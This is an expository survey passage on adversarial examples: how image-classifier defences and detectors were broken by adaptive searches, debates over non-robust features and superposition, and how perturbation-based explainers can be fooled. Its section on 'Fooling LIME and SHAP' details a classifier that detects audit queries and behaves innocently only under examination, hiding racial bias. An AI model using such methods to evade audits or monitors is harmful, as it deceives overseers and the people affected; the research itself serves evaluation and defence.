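Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in this evaluation, so they examined the terms the detector sums. The shift g is large if noise brings another class close to the predicted one, or if the predicted class had an unusually large lead before the noise. PGD tends to produce a large lead because it keeps raising the loss after the answer has flipped. A search for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the answer. Averaging over noisy copies of the input makes the wrong answer more stable, but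 still tends to produce an abnormally large lead.

The attack used PGD to make the network's scores for the altered photograph look ordinary, by matching them to its scores for an unaltered image of another class. With a budget of 8/255, this always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the results. A stronger version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged the matching over noise, the detector caught none, though it flagged some clean images.

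The original measurements were sound for the images that PGD had produced, but Roth and colleagues had mistaken a tendency of PGD for a property of adversarial examples in general. Rossolini's later results fit this explanation, since PGD found narrow failures on images where a noise-averaging search found broader ones.

### Random changes as a defence

A simpler defence adds noise to every input before classification, in the hope of masking any searched perturbation. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared several kinds of noise with fixed changes such as compression and reduced colour depth. The size of the change mattered much more than its type, and at their best settings all the defences worked about equally well against an attacker who did not know about them. They raised accuracy on searched images from 0% to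 about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet.

That similarity makes the defences easier to attack. The attacker only has to move the image far enough past the boundary that noise of that size no longer brings it back. Dziedzic and Krishnan simulated an attacker who guessed that the defence was Laplace noise and adjusted the search for it only once. Accuracy fell to 24% when the defence used Gaussian noise and to 3% when it used compression. With unlimited adjustments, accuracy fell to zero.

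They found that such defences offer almost no protection against defence-aware attacks unless the network sees the same changes in training. A network trained with noise before every convolutional layer did better, but its accuracy fell by about a further 10% when the attack averaged the gradient over ten draws of the noise. They concluded that the noise was still partly masking the gradient, so some of the network's remaining robustness may not be real either.

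### Cheap warning signs

Random noise is a poor defence, but it can help expose other poor defences. If a defence moves the decision boundary away from an image, fewer noisy copies of that image should cross the boundary. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. Under the half-space formula of Ford and colleagues, doubling the image's distance from the boundary would cut that rate to about two in a million, whereas a defence that only masks the gradient would leave it at 1%.

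Ford and colleagues ran this test on several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. By contrast, training an ImageNet network on noise raised its accuracy on noisy images from 40.3% to 67.5%. The test needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort its results, and the designers of these defences could have run it before publishing. A poor result is still only a warning sign, because the digit network of Mądry and colleagues did worse in noise despite its real resistance to small changes.

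Carlini and colleagues collected further checks in 2019. Most of them compare two searches, one of which should always do at least as well as the other.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Unguided random sampling should never find an error that a gradient search misses | The gradient search can reach the same points and has more information |
| Many steps should cause at least as many errors as one | A longer search can keep the best result so far |
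| A larger budget should cause more errors | It includes every change that the smaller one allows |
| An unlimited search should always succeed | It can turn the image into one of another class |
| A search with full access to the network should beat one that sees only its outputs | It can ignore the extra information |
| Doubling the number of steps should make no difference | Otherwise the search had not finished |

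One suggested sampling check draws a few hundred thousand random perturbations for each of about a hundred images. The tester should compare the results with those of the adaptive search image by image, because an average can hide images on which sampling did better. The tester learns little if sampling finds no perturbation that fools the model.

Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. For example, the evaluation in *The Odds are Odd* looked sound but still missed the defence's weakness. But the checks would have exposed flaws in many weaker evaluations, including recent ones. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the evaluation of a defence called Sabre reported higher accuracy against 100 steps of PGD than against a single step. It didn't test random noise or use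 a gradient-free search. Fixing one line of code broke the defence.

A newer check tests whether the search is strong enough to find adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a method by Zimmerman and colleagues, who replace the last layer of the defended network and retrain it so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. If the search misses one for any input, the search is too weak to support any claim about the original network. The defence in the paper's title had large random spikes in its loss, and averaging over the randomness was again enough to break it.

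### Standard searches and the position in 2026

Much of the problem was that researchers chose the settings for attacks on their own defences. Croce and Hein tried to remove that choice with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four searches with fixed settings: two versions of PGD with different losses, a search for the smallest change that alters the model's classification, and Square Attack. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

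It helps to use different searches because a defence that defeats one may not affect another. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the four searches failed badly, but at least one always worked well. Two searches with the same success rate may also succeed on different images, in which case they find more errors together than either does alone. Square Attack uses no gradients, so every run includes one of the checks for gradient masking.

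RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it also lists the best known accuracy for each defence, which can include results from stronger attacks. These results matter because AutoAttack is not defence-aware. For instance, none of its searches is designed to keep the scores ordinary, so it would probably not have exposed the detector built by Roth and colleagues.

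AutoAttack remains the usual benchmark, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, published between 2018 and 2024, on the leaderboard for a perturbation budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very large network, WideResNet-94-16, in first place. One entry that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from the leaderboard in March 2026 is a somewhat smaller network that correctly classifies 88.74% of clean images and 66.10% under AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training in 2018 with almost the same budget, so there has been real progress, but the smaller network still misclassifies about a third of images under attack.

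*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence is satisfactory overall. Adversarial training still withstands attacks designed with the defence in mind, but it works less well for large models, lowers accuracy on clean images and does not protect against kinds of change not used in training. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee usually excludes some changes that are too small for people to notice.

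Defences for language models have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve of them. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rates were above 90% for most of the twelve.

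## Training on searched changes: features that people cannot see

Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences, possibly because it changes which features a network relies on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help distinguish classes. Ordinary training leads a network to use these patterns, and an adaptive search can change the network's answer by altering them. To test this, they trained new networks on images that matched their labels only through a change found by search.

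### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number, such as how furry an image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

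E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary inputs, but a search can reverse the correlation.

Suppose that images with 3,072 pixel values contain two features. A shape covering 100 of the values is 0.5 brighter than average in one class and 0.5 darker in the other, and 95% of images fit this pattern. Each of the other 2,972 values is on average 0.01 brighter in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, but varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. People could not see such a faint difference. But averaging the 2,972 values reduces the independent variation to about 0.0018, so the average identifies the class almost perfectly.

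| Feature | Correlation with the label | After the worst change of 0.02 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Visible shape | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Faint brightness | 0.98 | −0.98 |

In ordinary training, a network can lower its loss by using the brightness, because brightness correlates with the class in unaltered images. Adversarial training measures the loss after a search has altered the image, and the brightness then indicates the wrong class.

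Giving up a non-robust feature can make a classifier less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. The most accurate classifier weights each input value by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose each input has two independent values. One averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so their weights are 1 and 40. The classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but the centre of each class lies only 0.125 from the decision boundary.

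Adversarial training in this model has the same effect as overstating the variances, especially the small ones. The formula includes a constant that grows with the budget. Setting this constant to 0.1 makes the two weights almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.85. The distance to the boundary rises to 0.77, and accuracy falls to 86.4%.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

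1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Assign each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to find a small change that makes the network classify the image as the target. The L2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet.
4. Relabel the altered image with the target class.
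5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their true labels.

Under the fixed rule, every cat in the CIFAR-10 training set is labelled "deer". The whole set looks mislabelled to a person, but networks trained on it classified many ordinary images correctly.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
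|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed toward a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed toward the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" might score about 58%. But the new labels would not bias the networks toward that answer, because random targets are spread evenly and the fixed rule gives all the dog photographs another label.

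The fixed rule is the stricter test because it consistently pairs the visible features of each class with a wrong label. A network that learned only those features would label cats as deer and get almost every ordinary image wrong. The trained network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned something from the searched changes that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the target class.

This could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The better a design scored on ordinary test images after this training, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that design.

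### Training on robust features only

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they picked another at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same values as the first in the network's last internal layer. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Any feature that the network ignored still came from the randomly chosen image, so it had no link to the label.

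They then trained a new network on these rebuilt images without any search. As a control, they rebuilt the images using a network with ordinary training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, L2 budget 0.25 | Under PGD, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
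| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone therefore produced some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Some of the measured robustness may also depend on the test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network and tested it with AutoAttack, the standard set of four searches. Accuracy was 18.9% at a budget of 0.5, and fell to about 8% when the network was trained without randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images.

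### Why random noise could not carry the signal

If random noise of the same size replaced the searched changes, the relabelling experiment should fail. This is inferred from how the training set would be made, not measured. With random target classes, neither the photograph nor the noise would be related to the label, so the new network would have nothing to learn and would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, only the visible features would be related to the labels, so the network would learn to label cats as deer, for example, and score close to zero.

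A tester could make the noise informative by adding the same random pattern to every image with a given label. A network could learn these patterns, but they would not help it on the test set because they do not occur in ordinary photographs. Searched changes do help because the search follows the gradient of a network that has already learned from real images.

Random changes also mostly cancel out, as they do at a flat boundary. In the brightness example, randomly moving each value up or down by 0.02 typically shifts the average by less than 0.0004. That shift is about a twenty-seventh of the signal that a search can reverse.

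In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Menn, Feng and Lee measured this difference on networks that were already trained. They moved every pixel value of 200 ImageNet photographs up or down by 0.02 at random, and the average accuracy of four networks stayed at 81.8%. When they used changes of the same size that a search had fitted to one of the networks, a ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 83% to zero and the average of the other three fell from about 81% to 63.3%. The experiment did not test training on either kind of change, so it supports only part of the inference about training.

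The inference also requires the tester to choose the labels without consulting a network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. These errors can be informative, since a network that mistakes a cat for a dog may have picked up something doglike in the picture. If a tester added noise and then used a network's wrong answers as labels, a new network might learn from those answers even though the noise carried no signal.

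Noise can still weaken non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues expect noise added during training to harm them more than robust features, so the model relies on them less. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 per pixel value would lower the brightness feature's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 91%, while the visible shape would stay about as reliable.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

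In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper. One of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. Nakkiran changed PGD so that each step pushed one ResNet-18 toward the target class while keeping ten others on the true class. These changes fooled the first network but almost never a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with the fixed rule and changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value.

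| Search | Fooled the network under attack | Fooled a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the relabelled images: true labels | Accuracy after training on the relabelled images: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's version | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call cats deer, as a person learning from them would have. The searched changes had exploited quirks of one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls blind spots in a particular set of trained weights "adversarial bugs."

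The results for ordinary PGD also suggest that the balance between hidden and visible features depends on the search. With the budget of 8/255, the new network's predictions matched the visible features more often than the hidden ones. The order reversed with an L2 budget of 2.5, where the network had 33.2% accuracy on the true labels, which match the hidden features, and 27.3% on the shifted ones.

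Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so its vulnerability came from overfitting.

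Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing a model's bugs will not make it robust. They added that Nakkiran's images fit their account of transfer, because the changes to those images fooled no other network, and a new network trained on the images learned nothing useful from the changes.

Their definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because, for any robust feature, someone can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one can also satisfy the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but answer that the new networks would not have generalised from such combinations, so their experiments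 support a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

### Leakage from visible features

The searched changes might also have contained faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a search can move it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. The search then moves it by 0.1 toward the assigned label in every image, which creates a correlation of 0.1 that a network can learn. With the fixed rule, the feature starts at −1 relative to the new label and the search raises it only to −0.9, so it is still negatively correlated with that label.

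*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this by training a linear model on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features from a robust classifier. With random targets, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. With the fixed rule, the model scored 6.8%, which is below chance.

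The 63.3% therefore overstates what non-robust features can do, and more complex robust features could have leaked as well. The 43.7% from the fixed rule is stronger evidence, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it.

### Do the features help with other tasks?

Li and colleagues question whether a feature should be called useful if it helps only with the kind of training that produced it. They built robust and non-robust versions of the images using classifiers trained on labels, then used each version for four kinds of training: ordinary classification and three methods that use no labels. Those three were matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise with a diffusion model. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with natural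 images.

For CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust ones. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training on Tiny-ImageNet | Ratio with robust features | Ratio with non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |

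Adversarial examples showed a similar pattern. They transferred well between classifiers with different network designs, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

Their control experiment complicates that conclusion. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy when used for contrastive learning, but only 18.7% for ordinary classification. So other kinds of training can have their own non-robust features. The relabelling result still holds for image classifiers, because the new networks used the hidden features to classify unseen photographs. But Li and colleagues' results make it less likely that these features capture much about the objects themselves.

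*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain useful non-robust features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that such features can cause errors in ordinary networks even on photographs that nobody has altered. It identifies a set of standard test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones.

### Recognisable shapes in searched changes

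Some of what a search changes may be more familiar to people than it looks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that are entangled with visible ones. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and ran searches on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. When they averaged the 2,700 searched changes for each photograph, they found visible shapes.

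A change from a single network looks like static, but changes averaged across networks often showed the outline of the object in the photograph, such as a shark or a frog, with light and dark reversed. Adding this outline to the photograph lowers the object's contrast. When Menn and colleagues showed people the averaged changes without the photographs, they chose the right class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. VGG-16, a network not used to make the changes, recognised 56.0% of the averages and 5.5% of the changes from a single network.

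The averaged changes, scaled to 0.02 per pixel value, cut the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Menn and colleagues then split the changes into the parts covering the object and the background. Depending on the search method, the object part alone reduced accuracy to 32–37%, and the background part alone to 61–69%, although the background was larger. The outlines also appeared with Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and without the noisy copies.

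Averaging keeps what the 270 networks have in common and cancels what is particular to each, though the cancelled part can still cause errors. In the 2022 experiments by Menn and colleagues, the ResNet-50 classified 13% of the photographs correctly after the averaged change, which people could recognise, but none after a search on that network alone. A single network may therefore have weaknesses that look meaningless and that other networks do not share.

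Menn and colleagues suggest that the shapes partly explain the relabelling result, since the altered images may contain visible traces of the new class. The recognition test supports this only indirectly, because its searches could end in any wrong class, while Ilyas and colleagues aimed at a chosen one. Searches that can end in any wrong class mostly weaken the original object. When Menn and colleagues aimed at "tiger", a Siamese cat gained orange fur and stripes, but they describe such effects as subtler and less consistent across networks.

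### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for a cause inside the network. In this paper, which they first posted in October 2025, a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction among its internal values. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one concept also affects the readings of others. If h is the network's internal state, vᵢ the direction of concept i (with length 1) and aᵢ its strength, the reading for concept j is

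vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other concept i.

This sum is the interference, and it is small for an ordinary image because the image activates few concepts at once. A search can activate many concepts in a combination that no natural image would produce.

Suppose that 100 other concepts each overlap with concept j by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. A search can shift each one by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the reading for j. Together the shifts raise that reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if concept j were fully present. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is 0.1.

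Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task where each input supplies evidence for several classes. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so a program can recompute it after any change. They passed the evidence through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, and calculated the most damaging direction from the resulting overlaps. PGD found almost the same direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with 0.00 for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

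The overlaps also predicted whether adversarial examples would transfer between networks. Networks trained on inputs with strong correlations arranged their concepts in nearly the same way, and 98% of the adversarial examples made for one also fooled another. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred. Stevinson and colleagues credit *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) with showing that interventions on superposition can control a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples.

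### Common corruptions and search on the same vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then put a bottleneck just before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When the bottleneck had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted much of how a search changed the class scores. For example, when a search made the model classify a truck as a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

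They also tested whether a tight bottleneck makes a network worse at everything. They used CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 common kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and weather effects. Like random noise, this damage does not depend on the network's responses. The search used PGD and could change each pixel value by at most 2/255.

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images | Accuracy under search |
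|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

As the bottleneck tightened, accuracy on damaged images fell by 27 percentage points, while accuracy under search fell by about two. An engineer comparing these networks on damaged images would choose the widest bottleneck, but that choice would barely improve resistance to search, which was poor in all four networks.

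Networks with tighter bottlenecks did worse on damaged images mainly because they were less accurate on clean ones. For every bottleneck, accuracy on damaged images was between 85% and 87% of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability to searched changes is not just a result of reduced capacity.

The results do not show that more superposition made these transformers more vulnerable to searched changes. Accuracy under search was 15% of clean accuracy with ten dimensions and 20% with two, so the network with the most overlap lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy. On the artificial task, however, tightening the bottleneck made networks much more vulnerable. The evidence for superposition in the transformers comes from the pattern of the searched changes rather than from how often they succeeded.

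Search also worked with ten dimensions, where the classes overlapped little and the overlaps predicted little of its effect, so some other weakness must have contributed, perhaps overlap between concepts in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. A search exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so removing one cause may leave a network almost as easy to fool.

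## Explanations built from random changes: how a model can hide what it uses

A model can be accurate while relying on something it should not use, such as a non-robust feature that people cannot see or an obvious one like a defendant's race. To find out what an answer depends on, engineers often run an explainer, a program that changes an input many times, records the model's answers and gives each feature a weight. Two of the best-known explainers, LIME and SHAP, choose their changes at random. They can expose a fault in a model that was not built to fool them, but someone can also build a model that decides real cases by race without the explanation showing it.

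### How LIME and SHAP work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one answer at a time and needs no access to the model's internals.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Switch off a random selection of parts by deleting the words or greying out the patches. For a table of numbers, add random noise to the entries instead.
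3. Run the model on the altered input and record the output.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, giving more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from a small number of parts.
6. Read off the coefficients. A large one suggests that the answer depends heavily on that part.

If x is the original input, z an altered one and z′ the list of parts still switched on, LIME looks for coefficients w that minimise

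Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w · z′)², with π(z) = exp(−D(z, x)²/σ²),

where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

LIME recovered more than 90% of the features used by simple classifiers that relied on at most ten known features for any input. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

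SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. Suppose that a loan score is 0 with no information, 30 with income alone, 10 with occupation alone and 60 with both. Income contributes 30 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its weight is 40. Occupation gets the remaining 20. For M features, the weight of feature i is

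φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

summed over every set S of the other features.

Most models cannot run with missing entries, so SHAP usually fills the gaps with values from other records. Trying every set of features would take too long when there are many, so a version called Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear formula to a sample of masked inputs, much as LIME does. Both methods infer how much a model relies on each feature from its responses to random or masked inputs, many of which are unlike any the model will receive in use.

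### A classifier that behaves well only under examination

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) turned this into an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and must let regulators query it. The company adds a harmless classifier and a detector trained to tell real records from the kind that explainers generate. The system then uses the biased classifier for records that look real and the harmless one for the rest.

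They tested this on three datasets about people. In each, the biased classifier used only the sensitive feature. The harmless one used an invented feature unrelated to race, except on German Credit, where it used the loan payment as a share of income. Without the disguise, both explainers ranked the sensitive feature first. The table shows how often the disguise removed it from first place on records held back from training.

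| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Removed from first place, LIME | Removed from first place, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida, risk of reoffending) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, while the coefficient for the invented feature went from 0.0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless classifier combined two invented features. Race was then no longer the top-ranked feature for only 67% of COMPAS records, and the share of white residents was no longer top-ranked for only 71% of communities. SHAP's weights must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, which tends to spread them over several features when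 no single one stands out.

The classifiers built to fool LIME gave the same answer as the biased classifier on every real record. Those built to fool SHAP matched it on 91% of COMPAS records, 80% of German Credit records and 75% of communities. If the invented feature is a coin toss, it agrees with the biased rule half of the time, so a 25% mismatch implies that the detector mistook about half of the real communities for synthetic ones. The classifier did use the innocent feature for those communities, so the innocent explanation was true for them. A mismatch this large is not inherent in the method. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack and measured 97% agreement on the communities dataset.

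The attack also has to suit the explanation method. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor who uses a method the company did not prepare for may therefore still see the bias. But when Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood from a fifth of its default value to slightly above the default, the attack worked just as well.

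### Why random changes give the disguise away

The detector can easily spot altered records because random changes break the links between columns. Suppose a table of loans lists the amount borrowed and the monthly repayment, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the two is typically 0.14 in real records. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each column widens the typical gap to 1.42. If the values are normally distributed, a rule that flags any gap above 0.42 catches about three-quarters of the altered records and flags only 0.3% of the real ones. In a table with several linked columns, the detector can check many such gaps.

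When Slack and colleagues plotted real and LIME-style COMPAS records in two dimensions, the two groups were clearly different. SHAP's queries are harder to detect because each value comes from a real or typical record, and only the combination of values is unusual. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the detectors were 99% accurate on LIME's queries and 71% to 85% accurate on SHAP's.

Drawing more samples does not solve the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the model's behavior on records that nobody will ever submit.

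Unrealistic queries can produce misleading explanations even when nobody is trying to hide what the model uses. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) points out that blurring or greying out a patch can change a detector's output either because the patch mattered or because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, and an explainer cannot distinguish the two causes.

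In these experiments, counting the real decisions for each group would have exposed the bias, because the biased classifiers were so extreme that one group never received the outcome the other did. A difference between groups does not prove that a model relies on race, since other features may be linked to race, but it would at least have contradicted the innocent explanation. A more direct test is to change only race in a real record. Every other entry stays the same, so the detector has less evidence that the record was altered.

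### Search can make an explanation unreliable too

An adaptive search can also change an explanation without changing the model or its answer. Suppose a score is the larger of two averages: the brightness of the left half of a picture, 0.51, and that of the right half, 0.50. Only the left half affects the score, so a gradient-based explanation gives it all the weight. Darkening every pixel on the left by 0.01 and brightening every pixel on the right by 0.01 swaps the two averages. The score is still 0.51, but all the weight is now on the right. If each half has 25,000 pixels, randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.01 changes each average by only about 0.00006, so the weight stays on the left.

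In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made this comparison on real networks. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed importance maps, which score each pixel by its effect on the answer, using three methods based on the network's internals: simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Then they changed the photographs in two ways. The first randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by a fixed amount. The second used a 300-step search to push the importance map as far as possible from the original without changing any pixel by more than that amount or changing the predicted label.

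Random changes of size 8, on a pixel scale up to 255, were enough to make the pixel rankings unstable, even without a search. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated lists would share about 2%, since an ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels. But the overlap overstates the effect of noise, because the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. Changes found by search reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation much further, and they could also move the highlighted area to a different object. In one photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, the search moved it to a cloud above the truck.

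The contrast between random and searched changes was sharper for influence functions, which explain a model's answer by estimating how much each training image contributed to it. Ghorbani and colleagues tested these on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. After random changes of about size 10, the old and new influences had a rank correlation of 0.8. After changes of size 8 found by search, they were essentially uncorrelated, and only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

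They trace the effect to high dimension and non-linearity. For a score of the form S = g(w · x), a perturbation δ changes every pixel's importance by the proportion

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

If all d weights are equal in size, matching the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight makes w · δ about √d times as large as random signs do. The same factor separates noise from search at a flat decision boundary. In this formula, all the pixels gain or lose importance together, so their ranking does not change. Moving importance between places requires at least two competing terms, like the two halves of the picture above.

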